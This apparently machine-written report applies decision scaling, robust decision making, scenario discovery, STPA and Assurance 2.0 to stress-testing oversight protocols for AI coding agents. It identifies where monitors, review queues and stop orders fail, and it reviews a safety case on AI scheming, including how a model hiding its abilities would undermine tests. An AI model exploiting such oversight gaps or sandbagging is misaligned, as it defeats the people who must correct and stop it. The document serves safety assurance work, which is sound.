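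*CA WATER COMMISSION* (Maven's Notebook, 2019) reports the results that John Andrew, a deputy director at the department, presented to the California Water Commission. They showed a 95% probability that carryover storage in Lake Oroville, the water left at the end of one year for use in the next, would be worse by mid-century. Andrew called it a near certainty that the project would deliver less water if the state took no action. Summer and autumn outflow from the Delta had a less than 50% chance of getting worse, but the model always met the legal requirements for that outflow first, then made deliveries, and stored whatever was left. The stress therefore appeared in storage and deliveries, and an analyst who measured only the legally protected flows would have missed most of the problem.

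The threshold was the system's historical performance, so the 95% is the probability of any decline, however small, not the probability that Oroville will run dry.

The stress test and the earlier study of 20 projections broadly agree on the direction of change. According to Maven's Notebook, 18 of the 20 projections showed less carryover storage in the reservoirs north of the Delta, and 16 showed lower exports. The two studies measured slightly different things, but a planner could have learned from either that storage would probably fall. The stress test also showed which combinations of warming and rainfall cause the decline. When new projections come out, planners can place them on the same map without retesting the whole system.

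The department used this advantage in 2023, when it prepared climate data for a report that local water agencies rely on. Earlier editions had provided a single future climate from the middle of the projected range. The department's *Risk-Informed Future Climate Scenario Development* (2023) describes a new stress test covering 0 to 5°C of warming and changes in precipitation from −25% to +25%. Engineers mapped 11 performance measures and chose the April-to-July flow of eight rivers to represent the rest, partly because operators and regulators cannot change it, so a new rule about water releases would not make the results out of date.

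The engineers then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to 27 estimates of climate change around 2043, drew 10,000 climates from it, and ranked them by the river flow each would produce. At what they call the 95% level of concern, 95% of the sampled climates give better results. Many combinations of warming and rainfall produce the same flow, so the engineers chose the most likely one, which is the closest to the centre of the distribution. For the 95% level, that climate was 1.8°C warmer and 1.8% drier than the baseline, compared with 1.5°C warmer and 1.5% wetter for the 50% level. A fairly small shift in climate therefore separates a middling outcome from one near the bad end of the range.

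The department uses the term "level of concern" because it does not know the true probabilities. For example, it had excluded two climate models that projected unusually fast warming, and other experts might have kept them. Those experts can substitute their own distribution and read new results from the same map. The department also found that a pure stress test produces dozens or hundreds of climates, often in formats that local agencies can't easily use, so it gave the agencies three climates instead.

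The published forecast also changed. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the 2021 edition projected a 9% decrease in the project's future supplies because of climate change. The later report projected a decrease of 13% to 23% over two decades, according to LAist. The department had also updated its climate data, so the new method may explain only part of the difference.

California has kept using decision scaling. For the 2023 update of the statewide water plan, Shipman, Perez and Arnold (2023) list 43 climates, each with 1,100 simulated years, and 946 model runs. Maendly and Schwarz (2025), in *Why Decision Scaling*, told other water modellers that the method reduces the department's dependence on a few climate models and helps to "depoliticize future scenarios" (meaning future climates). Both work for the department, so they are not neutral judges. But years of use show that the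 method is practical for a large system with many competing demands. It will not be clear until mid-century whether the method predicted the right weak points.

### Objections from decision theory

Both drawbacks that Helgeson finds in the bottom-up approach apply to decision scaling. The method defines the failure region by one starting plan, so it favours that plan, whereas decision theorists expect the columns of a decision table to be neutral between the options. In the Boston example, the line between "too dry" and "wet enough" marks where the existing reservoirs fail. If the city also considered a larger reservoir that would cope with half of the "too dry" climates, the "too dry" column would contain both successes and failures for that reservoir. The table would therefore describe it less precisely than the existing system.

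The usual reply is to repeat the analysis, starting from each plan in turn. Planners then see the problem from several angles, and learning where one plan fails may suggest a better one. Helgeson points out that this fits poorly with the common view that people should settle on a single description of a decision before judging the options.

The difficulty is smaller if planners keep the individual climates as well as the two columns. They can then test both reservoirs against the same weighted climates. If the existing system fails in 10% of them and the larger one in 5%, the comparison is fair whichever plan came first. Helgeson's objection is strongest when experts give a probability only for "too dry" as a whole, because planners then can't tell how much of that probability the larger reservoir would remove.

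The other drawback is that a binary loss treats a slight shortfall and a disaster alike. Two plans might each have a 10% chance of falling below 95% reliability, but when they fail, the first drops to 94% and the second to 60%. Both have an expected loss of 0.1, even though the first is clearly better.

Helgeson describes this as a trade-off for more credible probabilities. Scientists can estimate the chance of a broad category such as "too dry" with more confidence than the chance of each degree of dryness. Decision makers show which difference they most want to keep by choosing the threshold. This defence is reasonable if the threshold marks a real change in the consequences, such as taps running dry, but much weaker if it is a round number like 95%.

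Brown and colleagues allow planners to use a continuous loss instead, or to divide the climates by the scale of the impact. If the loss were the number of percentage points below 95%, the first plan would have an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the second 0.1 × 35 = 3.5. Both approaches require planners to know how probability is spread within the failure region, and the Boston study had at most five failing projections in any period. Dividing them into mild, serious and catastrophic failures would leave one or two in each group. A second threshold might be a workable compromise for an oversight protocol. The company could count cases in which the agent stops more than an hour late separately from those in which nobody can stop it at all.

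### What would take the place of the climate

An assessor applying decision scaling to the coding agent's protocol would need a substitute for each part of the Boston study. The choices below are only illustrations.

| Boston reservoirs | Oversight protocol |
|---|---|
| Temperature and precipitation | Flagged actions per hour, reviewers on duty, monitor downtime |
| Model of the reservoirs | Simulation of the monitor, the review queue and the halt |
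| Reliability of the water supply | Share of harmful actions after which the agent stops within the hour |
| Threshold of 95% | The lowest share the company will accept |
| 50,000 synthetic years | Many simulated shifts |
| 39 climate projections | Logs, staffing plans, incident records and expert forecasts |
| Variability held at its historical level | Reviewers' speed or the monitor's miss rate held at its current level |

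The review step alone is enough to show the procedure. Suppose each reviewer can read 20 flagged actions an hour, and the company wants reviewers to read at least 95% of them in the hour they arrive. The response function is:

*share read in time = 20 × reviewers ÷ flagged actions, up to a maximum of 1*

The share of flagged actions read in time falls below 95% whenever there are more than 21 per reviewer. One reviewer with 30 flagged actions on a quiet night reads only 67% of them in time, while three reviewers with 55 on a busy afternoon read them all. As with the hottest projections in Boston, the busiest hour is not the one that fails. With more variables, the failing conditions may form scattered pockets instead of lying on one side of a line, and a technique called scenario discovery can help describe them.

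The assessor would consult the company's records only after drawing this boundary. If 20 of the last 500 hours had more than 21 flagged actions per reviewer, and the assessor expects the coming months to be similar, the estimated probability of failure in a given hour is 4%. An assessor who expects the company to run twice as many agents next year can double the flagged actions in each logged hour and recount the hours that cross the same boundary.

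The time step also matters. Schwarz and colleagues used monthly figures and left short floods out of their study. Hourly figures for the review queue would likewise hide a burst of 40 flagged actions in five minutes.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers always read at the same speed. If the agent's actions became harder to interpret and each reviewer could read only ten an hour, the protocol would fail above ten flagged actions per reviewer. The three reviewers on the busy afternoon would then read only 55% of the flagged actions in time.

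## How robust decision making searches for failure conditions

Several factors could change at once, including reviewers' speed, the number of flagged actions, the monitor's miss rate, the length of its outages and the delay before a halt takes effect. An assessor can test ten values of each of two factors and draw the 100 results on a map, but 16 factors with only five values each produce about 153 billion combinations. Robust decision making (RDM) is a way of finding failure conditions when there are too many factors to map. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed it after arguments there in the 1980s about how to use combat simulations that nobody could validate.

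### Propose, test, revise

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running conventional analysis "backward". A conventional analyst predicts the future and then recommends a plan to suit it. An RDM analyst starts with a plan, often the current one, and uses a computer model to see how it performs under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, each representing one possible future.

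Stakeholders first agree on their goals, their options and the uncertain factors. Analysts run the plan through every future and store the results. They then look for what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. A scenario in RDM is a region of conditions, such as every future with low rainfall and high demand, whereas in threat modelling it is one chain of events. Once the stakeholders know which conditions make the plan fail, they revise it, compare the trade-offs and test it again. They stop when they settle on a plan that does well across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

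The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, had a 25-year plan from 2005 that did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 futures. The plan failed in a future if its cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. This happened in about 120 of the futures. Three of the six uncertain factors led to high costs, but only in combination: at least 10% less precipitation, at least 3% less water soaking into the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected.

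RAND then tried revised plans. One kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water, which left 25 failures. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. Most of the gain came from the rule for changing course, and an oversight protocol could include a similar rule. For example, the company might pause some of its agents whenever reviewers have more flagged actions than they can read.

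Decision scaling also begins with a plan and a threshold. The Boston study tested one set of reservoirs against two climate variables, while RDM analysts vary many factors together and expect to redesign the plan several times, testing each version in the same futures.

The two methods also tend to use probabilities differently. In decision scaling, planners estimate how likely the failing conditions are. RDM analysts can instead work out how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a second night reviewer costs $200,000 a year and would cut the company's losses in a year of long queues from $2 million to $500,000. If *p* is the probability of such a year, the reviewer is worth hiring when:

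*p × ($2,000,000 − $500,000) > $200,000*

This is true if *p* is above about 13%, so two managers who put the probability at 20% and 60% can agree to hire the reviewer without settling their disagreement. If one of them thought it was 5%, they would know to argue about whether it is above or below about 13%.

A factor that analysts hold fixed can decide the result. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors, including the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay, which ranged from none to all. According to Lempert and colleagues, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had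 assumed almost any other level of payment. An assessor of an AI oversight protocol who holds reviewers' speed at its current level could reach a wrong conclusion in the same way.

### Regret and absolute thresholds

The Boston planners used an absolute threshold of 95% reliability. RDM analysts often use regret instead, which compares a plan with the best available alternative in the same future:

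*regret = performance of the best plan in that future − performance of this plan*

The table gives invented figures for two oversight protocols. Performance is the share of harmful actions after which the agent stops within an hour, and regret is measured in percentage points.

| Future | Protocol A | Protocol B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 99% | 97% | 0 | 2 |
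| Busy month | 80% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Network outage | 40% | 42% | 2 | 0 |

With an absolute threshold of 95%, protocol A fails in the busy month and the outage, and protocol B fails in the outage. If failure means a regret of more than five points, protocol A fails only in the busy month and protocol B never fails. Regret measures the losses that the company could avoid by choosing differently, so it is useful for picking a protocol.

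Regret is a poor basis for a safety case. During the outage, the agent keeps running after more than half of its harmful actions under either protocol, yet neither protocol counts as a failure because there is no better option to compare it with. A safety case claims that a system is acceptably safe, which requires an absolute threshold. The company could choose between protocols by regret and then test the chosen one against the 95% threshold.

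### How PRIM finds a box

The stress test produces a table of hundreds or thousands of runs. Analysts usually use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) to find a pattern in the failures. PRIM outputs a box, meaning a range for each of a few inputs, such as more than 25 flagged actions per reviewer and a network delay of more than ten minutes.

*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) describes the procedure. The analyst samples the inputs evenly from their ranges, because under deep uncertainty nobody can agree on a better distribution, and labels each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. PRIM starts with a box around all the runs. It tries cutting a thin slice from either end of each input's range, makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest share of failing runs, and repeats.

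Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated shifts fail, and each slice contains 10% of the shifts still in the box. Cutting the 100 shifts with the shortest queues removes no failures, so 100 of the remaining 900 shifts fail, or 11.1%. Cutting the 100 shifts with the shortest network delays removes five failures, so 95 of the remaining 900 fail, or 10.6%. If no other cut does better, PRIM removes the shifts with the shortest queues, and the next slice contains 90 shifts. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut has little effect.

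Peeling stops when the box contains too few runs to judge. An optional step called pasting then widens the box wherever this does not lower the share of runs in it that fail. The analyst receives the whole series of nested boxes and chooses one. To look for a second box, the analyst removes the runs in the chosen box and starts again.

The later cuts depend on very few runs. If there are *N* runs in total and each slice takes a share *α*, the slice after *j* cuts contains:

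*n = α × (1 − α)ʲ × N*

With 1,000 runs and 10% slices, the slice after 20 cuts contains about 12 runs. If a quarter of the conditions in that slice lead to failure, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 12), or about 0.125. None of the sampled runs could fail, or half of them could, and PRIM might then cut in the wrong place.

Arzamasov and Böhm found that PRIM's boxes were "random to a high extent" when based on a small number of runs. They therefore train a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on the available runs. The forest predicts the labels of a much larger set of conditions, which PRIM then searches. This cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. The reduction would be valuable for an oversight protocol if each run took up reviewers' time, but most of the labels would be predictions, so the assessor should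 check the finished box against real runs.

PRIM also tends to overfit, describing accidents of the data, and it leaves some possible trade-offs unexplored, according to the conference slides *a generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018). The slides propose running PRIM on many different subsets of the inputs and merging the results. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2015) add that PRIM struggles with inputs of different types and accepts only two labels. A model of an oversight protocol would probably mix counts, such as flagged actions, with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the backup monitor is running. The two-label limit would force an assessor to run PRIM once for late halts and again for halts that fail altogether.

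### Coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts judge a box by two ratios:

*coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures*

*density = failures in the box ÷ all cases in the box*

A box with low coverage leaves out many failures, while a box with low density includes many conditions in which the plan works. Machine learning researchers call these ratios recall and precision. Interpretability, the third aim, is how easily people can understand the description. Analysts usually judge it by how many boxes there are and how many inputs each one restricts.

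The starting box has 100% coverage, but its density is only the overall failure rate. Peeling raises the density but lowers the coverage whenever a removed slice contains a failure. The analyst can recover the lost failures by adding more boxes, but readers then have more to remember.

The review queue shows why the aims conflict. Reviewers fall behind when each has more than 21 flagged actions, so the boundary on a map of flagged actions against reviewers is a sloping line, while the sides of a box always run parallel to the axes. In the simplest case, the map is a square, the boundary is its diagonal, the runs are spread evenly and every run on one side fails. The largest box that contains only failures then covers half of them, and *n* such boxes can cover at most *n*/(*n* + 1). Three boxes can cover 75% of the failures, but covering 99% takes 99 boxes.

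Replacing the two inputs with one, the number of flagged actions per reviewer, would be much simpler, because a single limit of 21 would then describe the whole region. Software can search for such combinations by rotating the axes of the map. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015) reports experiments in which users preferred the simpler and more accurate regions that rotation produced, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in concept. Managers would naturally watch flagged actions per reviewer, but few would know how to use a weighted sum of network delay and staff turnover, even if it fit the failures just as well.

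### The failures outside the box

Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied scenario discovery to water management in California. They ran many computer simulations and statistically analyzed the results to find the scenarios, meaning regions of conditions, that mattered most to decision makers' choices.

A few scenarios of this kind suit a policy debate, because people with different views of the future can remember them and discuss how to respond. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that such methods can repair conversations between experts, decision makers and the public. But a safety case has to account for every serious failure. Suppose two boxes together cover 75% of the failures in a stress test. If the company showed that its safeguards kept the protocol out of both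 boxes, a quarter of the known failures would remain, and they could include the worst ones, because coverage doesn't measure severity.

Summaries for managers can hide the failures that fall outside the described conditions. Lempert and colleagues wrote that the Inland Empire plan should do "reasonably well" unless all three adverse conditions occurred together. They gave no coverage figure for that combination, so a reader can't tell how many of the 120 failures lay outside it.

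*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a worked example from the makers of the free software package EMA Workbench, shows how much a convincing box can leave out. It uses Bryant and Lempert's 2010 data on biomass energy, which has 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs. Of these runs, 89 are cases of interest, which correspond to failures.

| Box | Inputs restricted | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
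|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Looser box | 4 | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Looser box with one limit removed | 3 | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Every run in the pure box is a failure, but an assessor who chose it for its density alone would have missed 44 of the 89 failures. The looser box restricts four inputs, but its limit on the cost of cellulosic fuel was weak enough that it could have arisen by chance. Removing that limit gave the last box, which is easier to explain and contains one more failure. If a company could avoid every condition in that box, the share of failing runs would fall from 10.1% to 2.7%, or 21 of the remaining 787 runs.

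The program then looked for a second box among those 787 runs and rejected the best one it found, which scored 0.35 against a required minimum of 0.8. The tutorial calls this score coverage, but it must be density, because no whole number of failures out of 21 gives exactly that figure, while 17 failures in a box of 48 runs does. Accepting the box would have captured 17 of the 21 remaining failures and raised total coverage to 96%, but it would also have included 31 harmless runs. An analyst who wants a simple description of the failures has good reason to reject such a box, but someone writing a safety case should probably keep it.

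The stress test had already found all 89 failures, and the boxes only summarise them. An assessor can examine the four still outside the boxes one at a time. Coverage does not account for failures that the test never found, because they are missing from the total as well.

Another option is to describe the safe conditions instead of the failures. The tutorial also uses a classification tree (CART), which divides the entire range of conditions into boxes. Three of the eight boxes it produced from the same data contained no failures, and together they held 618 of the 882 runs. A safety case could claim that the company operates only within boxes like these. The company would then have to avoid the conditions in the other 264 runs, although only 89 of them failed. It would also need new runs to test the claim, because the boxes were fitted to the old ones. Even if 600 new runs produced no failures,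 the failure rate within the boxes could still be as high as about one in 200, at the usual 95% confidence level.

RDM analysts sometimes use a computer to search for such exceptions. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, gives the example of a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. The researchers based their conclusions on a few of the model's 30 uncertain inputs, then varied the others to search for futures that would contradict those conclusions. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counterexample. An assessor could use the same kind of search to test the claim that a protocol holds everywhere outside the listed boxes. One counterexample would disprove the claim, but failing to find one would support it only to the extent that the search was thorough.

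### Proposals and completed work on AI

Nobody appears to have published a trial of RDM or decision scaling on an AI oversight protocol. Since 2025, several researchers have recommended RDM for AI governance, and at least one has completed an RDM analysis of economic policy.

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2025) used RDM to compare 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation. The model separates automation that replaces human labour from automation that improves processes already automated. Sytsma tested the packages across thousands of possible futures and judged them by income growth, inequality, regret and how often they met their targets. Whatever the policy goal, the best packages all strongly encouraged improving processes that were already automated. The study shows that analysts can apply RDM to a question about AI when they have a model of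 the system, but Sytsma's model describes an economy and contains no monitors, reviewers or shutdown procedures.

The other work on RDM consists of proposals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what should happen when prevention fails. It offers RDM as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts, and proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to specified crises, such as a cyber attack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory. An independent panel would choose the crises, so the registry would have the same coverage problem as any list of threats. Scenario discovery could help the panel by identifying combinations of conditions that nobody had thought to include.

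*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for a different purpose, helping officials choose which crisis-response capabilities to fund. Governments would write a broad set of AI crisis scenarios, again meaning possible events, and list the capabilities needed to respond. The list would be far longer than any government could afford.

Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes a shared model that policy groups could use with software such as EMA Workbench to test their plans against tens of thousands of futures. Drescher also warns that groups using versions of one model may all overlook the same failures. This warning also applies to safety cases, because if several AI companies tested their protocols with the same simulation, agreement between their results would be weak evidence that the simulation had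 left nothing out.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a simulation study, comes closer to oversight but doesn't use RDM. It tests a policy for deciding how much authority an organisation should give an AI system whose reliability it can't observe directly, and compares that policy with simpler ones under identical conditions. In the simulations, the policy reduced the AI's authority when its behaviour deteriorated and restored it when the evidence improved. But the stress tests only show how the policy behaves in a set of representative operating conditions that the designers selected. An RDM analyst would vary the conditions much more widely and look for the combinations in which the policy leaves an unreliable AI with too much authority.

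## The case for starting from the system and the safety argument

Testing a protocol under thousands of conditions requires a simulation, and a company may not have one. But the company should at least know which people and programs make up its oversight protocol and what each has to do. An assessor can start from those parts and ask how each instruction that passes between them could go wrong. If the company already has a safety case, the assessor can also start from the claims in it and look for reasons to doubt them. Researchers have tried both approaches on AI systems since 2025.

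### How STPA works

Safety engineers in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, safety is a matter of control, with people and machines keeping a system within safe limits by giving the right instructions at the right time. An accident can therefore happen even when no part has broken. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) preferred STPA to fault trees because a fault tree traces a bad outcome to the failure of particular parts.

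Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system will not accept, such as damage to customers' records. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards, one of which is that an AI works faster than its overseers can notice a problem and step in. Analysts reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which here is that the overseers must be able to detect and stop a harmful action in time. They also decide what should happen if the constraint fails. For example, the company might slow the agent until its overseers catch up.

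The next step is a diagram of controllers, which are the people, teams or programs that give instructions. Arrows pointing down represent instructions, which engineers call control actions, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. In the diagram by Carlucci and colleagues, a safety team and a software engineer both direct an AI coding agent, which changes the company's code. The agent is therefore both a controller and under the control of others. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of what the thing it controls is doing. A safety team that believes the agent is idle will not order it to stop, even if the stop command works well.

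The analysts then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For an order to stop the coding agent, the results might look like this:

| Problem with the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent is damaging records and nobody orders a stop |
| Wrong | The safety team stops an agent that is working normally, halfway through an update |
| Mistimed | The order comes an hour after the agent damaged the records |
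| Wrong duration | The team lifts a suspension before anyone has found the fault |

The last problem arises only with instructions that stay in force, such as a suspension. Carlucci and colleagues give no example of it for an order to shut down one running copy of an AI.

Finally, the analysts look for causes. They call each explanation a loss scenario, and it resembles the chain of events in threat modelling more than the region of conditions in RDM. A stop order could take effect too late because of a problem at any of four points in the loop. The safety team might know about the problem but have a slow approval procedure. The team might learn of the problem too late because the alert sat in a queue. The team might decide in time but have to pass the order through another department. Or the agent might stop at once, but other software might already have copied its faulty work elsewhere.

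In the slow approval procedure, the order is late even though every part works as designed, with an accurate alert and staff who follow the rules. As in OpenAI's September 2026 incident, a faster monitor would help little, so an analyst using STPA would look first at how staff make the decision and pass on the order.

Like a vulnerability-first assessor, the analyst starts from an unacceptable result and does not need to name an adversary. But the analysis produces a list of causes rather than a boundary. The company would learn that a long queue can delay the stop order, but not that its reviewers fall behind when each has more than 21 flagged actions an hour.

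### Results from studies of loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to compile a table of prompts for analysts. The table covers a simple loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. Many of the causes of loss of control lie with the people. Managers may refuse to switch off a system because the business depends on it, or relax a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet. They may also underestimate the AI and plan for a weaker system than the one they have, or overestimate it and give it work it can't do.

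The team tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to scan chat messages for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to use, and many of the prompts applied. Because the agency was imaginary, they had no record of real failures to check the results against. They also left out systems with several interacting AI agents and AI systems that modify their own training, both of which may be harder to control.

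Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company that they reconstructed from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They examined seven control actions, identified about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 general types. These include slow procedures, missing feedback, and reviewers who stop checking carefully because the AI's past work was good.

They also used a related method to check the published rules, and found about 50 omissions and inconsistencies. Four kinds of control had no named owner, including the power to pause or restrict a model and the duty to report incidents. The documents name an executive who can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with a matching power to cut back its use. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have such people without saying so publicly. An outside assessor would still have to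 ask who they are before relying on these controls in a safety case.

A third method, for studying ordinary variation in how people work, pointed to a problem for any company that tests its protocol only once. Exceptions to the rules can pile up, the agents can produce more code for the same number of reviewers, and a new model can arrive before anyone has adjusted the monitor to it. Each decision behind these changes may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. Carlucci and colleagues could not tell whether this is happening, because they had no data from inside a company.

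In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used STPA to identify causes that an existing safety case sketch had not listed. The hazards in the analysis came from a ready-made threat model, so the result does not show whether an assessor should start with threats or with the system.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

STPA is a way to look for faults in a protocol, but a safety case can also be unsound because its argument is faulty. A defeater is a reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or inadequately supported. Suppose the company claims that it can always stop the agent within an hour, and its evidence is 20 successful drills, all on weekday mornings. A record of a night when the stop took three hours would be a defeater because it would show that the claim is false. The lack of night drills would also be a defeater because it would weaken the support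 for the claim.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their 2021 method for writing and examining safety cases. Its users aim for a case with no remaining credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They investigate each defeater until they can refute it, repair the problem or accept the remaining risk. If the company holds night drills and they go as well as the morning ones, it has refuted the doubt. If the night drills are slow, the assessor sustains the doubt, and the company has to change either the protocol or the claim. The company might also accept a small residual risk, such as a power cut during a shutdown, but it then has to estimate that risk and explain why it is tolerable.

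A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument, whereas a failure condition is a state of the world. If a lone reviewer has 30 flagged actions in an hour, that is a failure condition whether or not anyone has written a safety case. The lack of night drills is a defeater even if the protocol works at night. An assessor who finds a failure condition that the safety case rules out has also found a defeater, and the lack of night drills is a good reason to test the night shift.

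The difference matters most when a company revises its safety argument. It could address the doubt about nights by hiring a second reviewer, which removes the failure condition, or by limiting its claim to the daytime. The narrower claim may be true, but limiting the claim doesn't make the night shift safer unless the company also stops running the agent at night.

Small doubts also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of an argument about AI and cyber attacks. It had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part:

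*0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95*

This calculation assumes that the parts are independent. Adding up the doubts is more cautious and gives almost the same answer, 7 × 0.7% = 4.9% total doubt. With 90% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be only 48% by multiplying and 30% by adding up the doubts. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify figures as high as 99.3%, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. They also recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

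### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0.

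Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts before comparing them. They then checked the logic step by step, weighed the evidence, drew a model of the system and developed three counter-arguments. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

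Their list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted itself. They fall into four groups, according to the part of the argument they attack:

| Part of the argument | Defeaters | Already noted by Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim | 1 | 0 |
| Which abilities a model needs to cause severe harm | 5 | 0 |
| Oversight, and the comparison with human staff | 6 | 5 |
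| Tests of the model's abilities | 8 | 5 |

The company had been open about weaknesses in its tests and its assumptions about oversight. All six doubts about the main claim and the abilities needed for harm came from the reviewers. This is only one case, but it fits the argument for outside challengers, since a team that has built its tests around a premise may struggle to question it.

The reviewers were concerned that the main claim was broader than the evidence. In the diagram of the argument, the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming in one kind of internal use. As the reviewers understood it, Google DeepMind chose the broad wording because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Even so, the safety case did not define severe harm or specify whether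 "internal" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments to cover the other routes to harm.

Google DeepMind argued that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Under this argument, the company only has to show that a model lacks at least one of them. The reviewers thought that a model with just one of the abilities might still cause severe harm, so they also wanted the company to have to show that the model has neither.

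That one word makes a large difference. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. The chance that at least one of them is right is:

*1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99%*

The chance that both are right is:

*0.9 × 0.9 = 81%*

The chance that the argument fails rises from 1% to 19%. The 99% figure was probably too high anyway, because a model that hid its abilities would make both sets of tests unreliable. Even the stricter argument would not support the broad main claim, since an AI can cause harm by mistake without either ability.

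The reviewers considered whether each test result was more likely if the company's claim was true than if it was false. Suppose a model that lacks an ability would fail a test 95% of the time, and a model that has it would fail 60% of the time because it uses the tools clumsily. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by only 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6. The reviewers thought such figures would be too subjective to publish, so they gave ratings in words. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the tests, but weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as roughly three distinct tests.

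Google DeepMind had also assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the stronger counterexample because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they bear more directly on the broad main claim than on the narrower one about scheming.

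Google DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the near future despite the defeaters it had listed. Assurance 2.0 would then have required it to estimate the remaining risks and explain why they were acceptable, but the reviewers found neither an estimate nor an explanation. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too harsh for a research paper. They also praised it for being more explicit about its argument than most public safety documents, and described its gaps as typical of the field.

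The reviewers found many of the problems when they first read the safety case, just after studying Assurance 2.0, so much of their criticism did not depend on the full three months of work. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more problems on that first reading. Expertise and a determination to find fault may therefore have mattered as much as the later steps. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of Assurance 2.0.

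A later study drew on a safety case and its review. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. Working through the safety case led them to change the decision and the system's design as well as the argument. A company would miss this benefit if it wrote its safety case only after finishing the design.

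### Omissions, cost and ranking

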